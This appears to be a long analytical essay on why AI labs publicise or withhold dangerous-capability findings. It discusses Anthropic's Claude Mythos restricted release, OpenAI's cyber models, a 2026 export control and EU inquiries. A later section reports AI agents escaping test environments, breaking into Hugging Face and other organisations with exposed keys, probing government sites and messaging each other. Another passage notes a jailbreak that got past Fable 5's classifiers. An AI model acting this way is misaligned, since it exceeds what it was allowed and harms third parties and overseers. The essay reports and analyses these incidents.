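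In this model, a lab has less reason to advertise danger as open-weight models catch up. This counts against the publicising hypothesis, which says that pressure makes labs advertise danger more. The hypothesis could still hold if pressure also raises G. When every supplier offers routine work cheaply, a skill that is hard to copy may be the main thing customers will pay extra for. Research cited by Björkegren found that the market share of open models in one marketplace moved with their relative price and ability, so customers seem to respond to such gaps. But for a 3-month lead to break even, G would have to rise from $40 million to about $67 million. Whether competition makes labs advertise danger more or less depends on whether it raises the value of standing out faster than it shortens their lead.

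The model also implies that labs should advertise most where their lead is longest. In late 2026 that would mean hacking rather than general office work. Warnings about skills that downloadable models already have should be rare, unless the lab issues them for some purpose other than sales.

For loss-of-control findings, G is zero or negative, because few customers will pay more for a model because it evades oversight, and some will leave. Publicizing these findings is therefore not profitable, however long the lab's lead is. A lab that cared only about profit would advertise its models' skill and play down their misbehaviour, as the selection hypothesis predicts. Cheap substitutes could make this worse, since worried customers can switch to them.

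The chance of being believed, b, matters just as much as the lead. If outside evidence raised b from 0.5 to 0.8, the lab would break even with a lead of just over 3 months. If buyers had heard too many alarming announcements and b fell to 0.25, it would need a lead of 10 months. But the details that would convince a sceptic would often also help a rival or an attacker, so raising b can also raise K.

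### Fewer findings to publish

A lab has to pay for tests before it has anything to publicise or hide. Suppose a test has a one in five chance of revealing a dangerous capability. With a 6.5-month lead, such a finding is worth $30 million after the cost of disclosure, so the lab should be willing to spend up to $6 million on the test for the sake of publicity. With a 3-month lead, the test has no publicity value because the lab would keep the result to itself. A shrinking lead can therefore discourage a lab from testing at all, which is the least visible form of suppression.

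Thin margins have the same effect because they leave less money for anything that does not bring in sales. Taboga argues that competitive pressure now falls mainly on the models themselves, and that a company relying on them for its profits may see its margins shrink before it can build other advantages. Safety tests are easy to cut because much of their benefit goes to other people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the market supplies too few evaluation tools and too little knowledge of how to check AI systems. Companies keep what they learn to themselves, and others repeat the same mistakes.

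Price pressure may not reduce every kind of spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Safety work makes the language model more valuable to them, but the provider collects only part of that value in fees, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's main analysis has one provider and no open-weight rivals. If a free alternative lowered the provider's fees by the same amount whether or not its language model was safe, an extra dollar spent on safety would earn as much as before, and the provider's investment might not change. But the analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. It also concerns money spent on making models safer, while a lab can cut tests for rare dangers without most customers noticing.

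Labs also have reasons besides publicity to test for dangerous capabilities. They need to know what safeguards to build, large customers ask for results, and some laws require an assessment. These reasons set a minimum amount of testing, so price pressure is most likely to affect the optional tests above it.

### What the model leaves out

The break-even model treats the lead as fixed, but an announcement can shorten it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a lab that has verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders patch their systems, but a rival lab also infers from it that the first lab has probably made progress, and may bring forward its own research. This hurts the first lab most when it has a valuable lead that the rival could still close, so labs in that position keep quiet more often.

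In Ding's worked example, labs with advanced projects report 18% of their dangerous findings and other labs report 28%. A larger reward for reporting raises these shares to 33% and 50%. But the rival then speeds up after every warning, rather than after about 61% of them, and the risk of an accident is higher than if no lab could issue warnings.

Ding's result is nearly the reverse of the break-even model's, in which the labs with the longest leads announce the most. Ding treats a long lead mainly as something a lab can lose by speaking, and a warning brings an advanced lab no more reward than any other lab. The break-even model treats a long lead only as a source of extra sales, and rivals never react. Which model is more realistic depends on how much competitors learn from an announcement. They probably learn little from a higher score on a benchmark they already use, but an unexpected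 skill may show them where to assign their researchers. Ding adds that if the lead is too long for a rival to close, news of progress would discourage the rival instead, and the lab would have less reason to hide it.

When Ding also lets labs report to defenders in confidence, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Both kinds of lab then report almost a third of their findings, and about a third of the advanced labs that report do so in confidence. A lab with a long lead therefore has a commercial reason to tell selected partners about a danger, in addition to any wish to protect them.

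Closed rivals can also end a lab's advantage before an open-weight model does. If OpenAI matches a new skill of Anthropic's model after two months, both labs can still charge more than the makers of open-weight models, but they have to share the customers. Estimating the announcement's value from Anthropic's lead over open-weight models would then give too high a figure.

Another omission is the possibility that the people running a lab want to prevent harm. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a study of whether to release model weights, Commey (2026) defines a private lab's payoff as its profit minus a share of the harm its decision causes. The share is zero for a lab that cares only about money and one for a lab that counts all the harm as its own loss. The same idea applies to disclosure. If a warning would prevent $500 million of harm and the lab counts a tenth of it, the warning is worth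 another $50 million to the lab. Ding shows that if a lab's only reward for speaking is preventing a shared accident, its voluntary warnings must reduce the overall risk, because otherwise it would not have paid to issue them. This guarantee fails if the lab also profits from publicity, because it may then issue a warning that does more harm than good.

Employees can make it expensive for a lab to withhold a finding. Those who think their company is hiding a danger may resign, as Jacob Coxon did over the risks he thought the leading labs were taking, or pass the finding to a journalist. If the chance of a leak is 30% and a leak would cost the lab $150 million, withholding the finding has an expected cost of $45 million. Loss-of-control findings may be the most likely to leak, because safety researchers care about them and companies have little commercial reason to publish them.

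The table shows how these changes affect the same lab. Disclosing still costs $100 million in each case, so the lab publicises if its expected benefit is higher.

| Assumption | 3-month lead | 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | $60 million: stay quiet | $130 million: publicise |
| The announcement lets open-weight rivals catch up two months sooner | $20 million: stay quiet | $90 million: stay quiet |
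| A closed rival matches the skill after two months and halves the monthly gain | $50 million: stay quiet | $85 million: stay quiet |
| The lab values the harm it prevents at $50 million | $110 million: publicise | $180 million: publicise |
| Silence has an expected cost of $45 million from leaks | $105 million: publicise | $175 million: publicise |

Modest changes reverse the decision in both columns, so the length of a lab's lead isn't enough to predict whether it will disclose a dangerous capability. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of a change, all else being equal.

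The chance to influence regulation could reverse competition's effect on disclosure. A frightening report may persuade officials to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, or to impose rules that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Such rules help a closed lab most when cheap competitors are close behind. A lab whose lead is shrinking could therefore advertise less but warn governments more.

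### What each hypothesis predicts

A single announcement will often fit all three hypotheses, so the useful evidence is in patterns across many findings. Ding warns that a rival's reaction proves little unless researchers check it against the rival's existing plans. The same caution applies to the dates of a lab's disclosures, since a system card published a week after a strong open-weight release may have been in preparation for months.

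| Hypothesis | Content | Timing | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicising | Prominent, detailed reports of dangerous skill and of loss of control | At launch or earlier, and more often after a strong open-weight release | Customers, investors and the press |
| Suppression | Fewer tests, missing results and vague wording for both kinds of finding | Late, often after a victim, outsider or regulator forces the issue, with less disclosure after a strong open-weight release | As few people as possible, mainly regulators in confidence |
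| Selection | Precise figures for skill, but vague or reassuring accounts of misbehaviour | Skill at launch, while the lead lasts; misbehaviour later, or after someone else reveals it | Customers and the press for skill; specialists and regulators for misbehaviour |

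## Publicising danger as a selling point: Claude Mythos and its precedents

The publicising and selection hypotheses both predict that a lab will announce a dangerous skill prominently when it launches a model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it declined to sell to the public because the model was so good at attacking software. Critics called the announcement marketing. They could point to 2019, when OpenAI withheld a model as too risky and then released it nine months later after seeing little misuse.

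### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it usually took a few tries to get a good one. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version 8% of the size, as MIT Technology Review reported.

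OpenAI cited no case of anyone misusing such a model and called its decision an experiment that might prove mistaken. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but it hoped that withholding its own version would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

In May OpenAI followed its refusal with a staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the gaps between releases left time to study each version's risks and benefits. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers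 judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

The full model followed in November. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably. In April 2026, less than three weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release models gradually and learn from how people used them. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among those who co-wrote the 2019 announcement.

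GPT-2 is a poor example of a lab using danger to sell a product, because OpenAI had no paid model in 2019. It did, however, end its section on the release strategy by saying it was hiring. The episode is more useful as a warning about how hard it is to predict what a release will do, since OpenAI's own researchers overestimated the effects of releasing GPT-2.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

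Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the new model had already found thousands of severe ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It would give access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. This arrangement, which Anthropic named Project Glasswing, is a restricted release, in which a company offers a model only to chosen customers or partners and gives danger as the reason.

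Anthropic's main argument was that defenders should have a head start, because it expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps including some who would not deploy their models safely. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Anthropic's researchers had been most concerned by the model's ability to build a complete attack out of the flaws it found. Before a general release, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block requests for such attacks, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model.

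The partners shared up to $100 million of free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. Quartz (2026) reported that a small group of users got into the restricted model without permission on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's systems.

On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) presented technical evidence. It described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, one of them 27 years old. It also reported a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

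More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues kept the details secret and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some of these flaws they published a hash of the report, a short code computed from its text. Nobody can work out the report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April, though not that the flaw it describes is real or serious.

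### Nine weeks to general release

In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it invited about 150 more organisations and again said it had not yet developed the necessary safeguards. One week later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale and described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

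Those safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid competition without finding a method that reliably got past them, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

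| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 and $125, after free credits |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, once vetted | $25 and $125, after free credits |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing partners | $10 and $50 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards | $10 and $50 |
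| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Everyone, with safeguards | $10 and $50 |

This division has lasted, apart from an interruption when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Anthropic's 2 June post is even more awkward. It said the safeguards did not yet exist, but Anthropic must have been well advanced with the release by then, because customers had already tried Fable 5 before it launched and outsiders had tested its classifiers at length. The last test results may have come back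 that week. Fable 5 also blocks most of what made Mythos Preview alarming, so the quick release doesn't show that Anthropic had invented the danger. But anyone who had relied on the 2 June post would have expected to wait much longer.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared the Mythos announcement to warning people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then selling them "a bomb shelter for $100 million". The bomb shelter is a better match for Claude Security, a code-scanning tool that Anthropic began offering to business customers a few weeks later, than for anything priced at $100 million. The $100 million in the announcement was credit that Anthropic was giving away.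 Altman was also promoting his own company, since he added that OpenAI would err towards giving more people access.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, was also suspicious. He and the other hosts of the All-In podcast questioned whether Anthropic was managing a risk or positioning itself, according to the summary in Shortform's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). Sacks reportedly conceded that the cybersecurity findings looked real. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had left out basic information such as the false-positive rate, here the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws.

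The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the danger was real but exaggerated, and felt that "we were played". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, he argued that the model was only somewhat better than its predecessors, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Anthropic had switched off a protection for its test that real attackers would face.

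In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport questioned how new any of this was. He noted that Anthropic had already said Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws, some decades old. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which he considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited researchers who had found some of the same flaws with cheap open-weight models, although in their tests they had pointed the models to the faulty code.

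The improvement looks larger on some tests than on others. Those benchmark scores mean that Mythos Preview failed half as often as Opus 4.6, and no model can gain many points as it approaches 100%. The Firefox test, in which successes rose from two to 181, left more room for improvement. But it was run without the usual protection, so it overstates what the model could have done to an ordinary person's browser. Neither result settles whether the improvement was "a step-change", as Cheng and colleagues called it. However, the policy institute IAPS found in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that independent evaluations, like Anthropic's, pointed to significant advances.

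One can accept those advances without accepting the most alarming language about them. Lewis, a technology specialist at the think tank CEPA, called it "sloppy thinking" to equate AI with nuclear weapons and denied that Mythos threatened anyone's existence. He also thought the disruption might finally make people take cybersecurity seriously.

### What the checks found

In its May update, Anthropic published the false-positive rate Khlaaf had asked for. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as severe. They confirmed 90.6% as real, a false-positive rate of just under 10%. But they confirmed only 62.4% as both real and severe, so more than a quarter of the flaws were real but less severe than the model had rated them.

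That result is less favourable than the one Anthropic gave in April, when contractors who checked 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaw. The corrected figure still supports the claim of thousands of severe flaws, since 62.4% of the 6,202 that the model had rated as severe is nearly 3,900. But the claim was still an extrapolation because, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outsiders had not reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate flaws of all kinds.

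By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed, according to Anthropic's public tally (2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the programmers responsible for the software, who had fixed 629. These totals include flaws found by other Claude models, so readers can't tell from them how much Mythos Preview contributed.

The fixes are better evidence than the reviews, because Anthropic hired the reviewing firms, while volunteers have little reason to fix flaws that don't exist. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The low overall number of fixes is weak evidence against the findings, because some programmers couldn't keep up with Anthropic's reports and had asked it to send them more slowly.

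Anthropic had real flaws to report, so Altman's bomb metaphor is wrong if he meant that the danger was imaginary. But truthful claims can still be marketing, and a company may choose which ones to publicise based on how much they will earn.

### What the restriction cost and earned

Anthropic's defenders can point to the sales it gave up by keeping its most capable model from most of its customers for nine weeks. Nobody outside the company knows how much those customers would have spent, but the All-In hosts discussed revenue of $30 billion a year. If a general release had raised that by 10%, the restriction would have cost Anthropic about $500 million.

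The true cost may have been much lower. A lab can't sell more than its computers can process, and Anthropic was short of capacity when it launched Fable 5. It told subscribers that they would lose the model on 23 June unless they paid extra, and that their access would return when it had enough computing power. If capacity was as tight in April, Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway. The $100 million in free credits was also little more than one day's revenue at $30 billion a year.

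In return, Anthropic got its model into some of the largest companies in the world, which could try it for free before paying. It also got high-level attention. According to Claw Times, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury secretary met the heads of major banks to discuss Mythos. Press coverage was blunter than Anthropic had been. Anthropic had written that it did "not plan" a general release, while a caption in Fortune's report on the later launch, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), said that Anthropic had deemed the model "too dangerous to release".

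Anthropic's prices are weak evidence that it charged a premium for exclusivity. Mythos Preview's output cost five times as much as Opus 4.8's, and the price fell by 60% when Anthropic opened this class of model to everyone. Exclusivity could explain both differences, but so could running costs, since a larger model costs more to run and a lab may learn to run it more cheaply over time. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offer a cleaner comparison. On 9 June, Anthropic charged the same for both, so buyers paid nothing extra for Mythos 5, the version it considered too risky to offer everyone.

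Anthropic did charge more for the whole class of model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's output also cost 57 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro's did in July. Two months of publicity about the model's power may have helped Anthropic charge these prices, but its launch post mostly promoted other skills, such as rewriting a large company's code in a day. Customers who wanted those skills had reason to pay whether or not they had heard about the hacking.

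### OpenAI restricts a model of its own

OpenAI initially took a different approach. In April it offered thousands of developers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for security work, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. Soon after mocking Anthropic's restrictions, however, Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to apply with their credentials (*After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*). OpenAI defended the plan as "responsible, trusted access for defenders" (Nextgov, *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026), which is close to Anthropic's case for Glasswing.

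The two companies were withholding different things, however. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI already sold GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 but was not meant to be much more skilled. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 for most security work, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber*. Altman could therefore say that he had kept his promise of broader access. By June Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement, with Fable 5 for everyone and a more permissive version of it for vetted users.

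In August OpenAI moved closer to what Altman had criticised, saying it was delaying a new model, Astra, because safety tests had shown critical hacking abilities. Days later it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of the model it was already selling, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This combination closely resembles Altman's picture of the bomb and the shelter. Anthropic's restriction in April is harder to dismiss as a sales trick now that its main critic, with a similar model, has also decided to restrict access. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's reasons were honest, since both companies could have been marketing.

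### Whether cheap models had anything to do with it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it compared the model with Opus 4.6, said that the new model had the highest coding scores of any yet developed, and warned that others would soon have similar skills. Mozilla also measured the improvement against an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not mention the price of rival models or whether anyone could download them. If competition from open-weight models had driven the announcement, Anthropic might have been expected to compare Mythos with these cheap substitutes.

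Anthropic came closest to discussing cheap competitors on 2 June, when it wrote that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner". It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic presented cheap models there as a threat that made Glasswing urgent, not as inferior products, but a customer could still read the passage as advice to buy now. The 6-to-12-month estimate was reasonable, since Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations by November, slightly sooner than Anthropic had predicted.

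Critics made the comparison between Mythos and cheap models to play down Mythos. Marcus and Newport both argued that open-weight models could do some of the same work. If buyers had believed this, they would have had less reason to pay Anthropic's price. The All-In hosts discussed Mythos and, in the same episode, open-source models catching up at much lower cost, but this is weak evidence of a link between the two.

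Fable 5's safeguards have a stronger connection to competition from cheaper models. Its classifiers screen for distillation as well as for hacking, biology and chemistry. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often to copy its abilities cheaply. Anthropic said that it had caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude for competing models in "authoritarian countries", and warned that such copies could spread powerful abilities without safeguards. The distillation classifier also protects Anthropic's lead over cheaper rivals. Limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations would also have made it harder to copy, although Anthropic did not give this as a reason in April.

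OpenAI was the more immediate competitor. Only a month after Mythos Preview became public knowledge, OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which performed at roughly the same level. Two of the partners in that release, Cisco and CrowdStrike, were also launch partners in Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. They could compare the two closed models directly, months before any open-weight model performed nearly as well. In the break-even model, the gain from publicising a skill shrinks once a closed rival matches it, and OpenAI took half the time assumed in the model's example. Anthropic would have had reason to announce its findings quickly even if no open-weight model had existed.

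The restriction plainly brought Anthropic commercial benefits, but to show a commercial motive, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic would have behaved differently without them. An email from OpenAI shows what such evidence can look like. In October 2022 Altman told his board that he wanted to release a model people could run on their own computers before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and is reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the head of a closed lab planning a release partly to weaken competitors, including makers of open models. Marcus and Newport cite nothing of this kind about Mythos, and rely on the gap they see between what the model could do and how Anthropic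 presented it.

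## What a frightening finding costs the lab that reports it, and what the law makes it report

Two months after Anthropic described how well Mythos could attack software, the US government forced the company to withdraw its newest models of that class. A warning that impresses customers can also reach officials, campaigners and lawyers, and any losses they cause the lab are part of the proprietary cost of disclosure.

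### The June export control

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading lab's models, not only Anthropic's.

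On Friday officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The order, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

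The two sides disagree about what happened in between. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused. Officials had other grievances. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a couple of weeks earlier they had threatened export controls because Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that Anthropic had then revoked that organisation's access. Anthropic had also been fighting with the Pentagon since at least March.

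Anthropic's own warnings probably made the government more willing to impose the controls, though they did not prompt them. Sacks held the company's past lobbying against it, saying it had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. The digital-rights group EFF opposed the controls but also thought Anthropic had added to public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release.

The jailbreak itself supports the same conclusion. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had good reason to play the matter down, but dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model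 built to write secure code. If they were right, the same discovery about almost any other model would have gone without alarm. Officials were alarmed because Anthropic had spent two months telling them what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

Another explanation is that the administration disliked Anthropic. That would also explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, though it was nearly as good at hacking. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction had led to the controls. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has published the internal discussions that would show how much each mattered.

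In April, critics pointed to open-weight models to argue that Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested. In June, Anthropic used the same comparison in its own defence. Its position was consistent, because the defence concerned what the jailbreak had released from Fable 5, and in the same post Anthropic still called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But a lab has more reason to mention cheap substitutes when it wants to avoid regulation than when it is selling its models.

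The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on malicious users before publishing them. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

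The threat of another order may have hurt Anthropic more than the nearly three weeks in which the models were unavailable. The company, valued at $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to sell shares. In an interview for *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" and said foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries. *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (Axios, 2026) noted that OpenAI's valuation, like Anthropic's, depends on customers around the world adopting its best models.

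In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had critical hacking abilities and that it was delaying the release. If the episode had taught labs to keep quiet about such abilities, OpenAI should have been among the first to do so. Labs may instead have learned to involve officials earlier.

### Agents that left their test environments

Incidents in which models leave a test environment on their own are harder to present as a selling point than jailbreaks, which show that users can misuse a model. Four sets of such incidents became public between July and September 2026.

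| Incident | When it happened | When the lab disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Late July | About three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | 25 September | Weeks or months |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet from a closed training run | 20 September | By 26 September | Under a week |

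On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and made its first disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the first signs to late May, about eight weeks before that disclosure. An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what those messages meant. OpenAI therefore seems to have disclosed late because it failed to recognise the finding, not because it decided to hide it, though this is the company's own account.

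OpenAI also had little choice by then, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and was already reconstructing it. Other AI executives demanded more detail than OpenAI's first statement gave, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on four other services. It had promised more detail from the start, so outside pressure may have sped up the later disclosures without being their only cause.

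Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Publishing its findings led to a European inquiry into what had been a private embarrassment.

The incidents on government websites were milder. Agents working for OpenAI found keys for requesting data from the Department of Education, but gathered only public information. Others copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an education department site. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) says OpenAI had not confirmed this.

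Hours after disclosing those incidents, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training of its latest models. The immediate reason was that on 20 September a different agent, during a training exercise meant to use a stored copy of the web, had found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted training, evaluation and tool use for all of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*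 (2026).

The selection hypothesis predicts that labs will report misbehaviour vaguely and late. OpenAI gave a specific account within a week and stopped work on its most valuable models, which is hard to explain as advertising. But Transluce's report meant that outsiders were already watching OpenAI's agents, and a company facing a series of stories about misbehaviour may gain more from looking careful than from saying nothing.

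The US government reacted much more mildly than it had in June. President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and suggested that he planned no crackdown. The government had withdrawn two models over a jailbreak that experts considered minor, yet it let OpenAI carry on after agents had broken into another company and misbehaved on federal websites. A lab can't easily predict how much a finding will hurt it when that depends so much on its relations with the people in office.

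### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed the requests in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

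On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So neither company had been accused of breaking the law. The Commission still wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

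The legal dispute is about timing, because the EU AI Act exempts research and the models escaped while the companies were testing them. Stanciuc's account gives the opposing view, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems easier to claim for the unreleased model that did most of the damage than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was already selling Sol, and Sol's agents copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset.

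### A lawsuit and a public statement

A lab's warnings can also be used against it in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. An executive who gave such a warning in an interview took almost no legal risk at the time, but the plaintiffs can now quote it to argue that the company knew of the danger and carried on.

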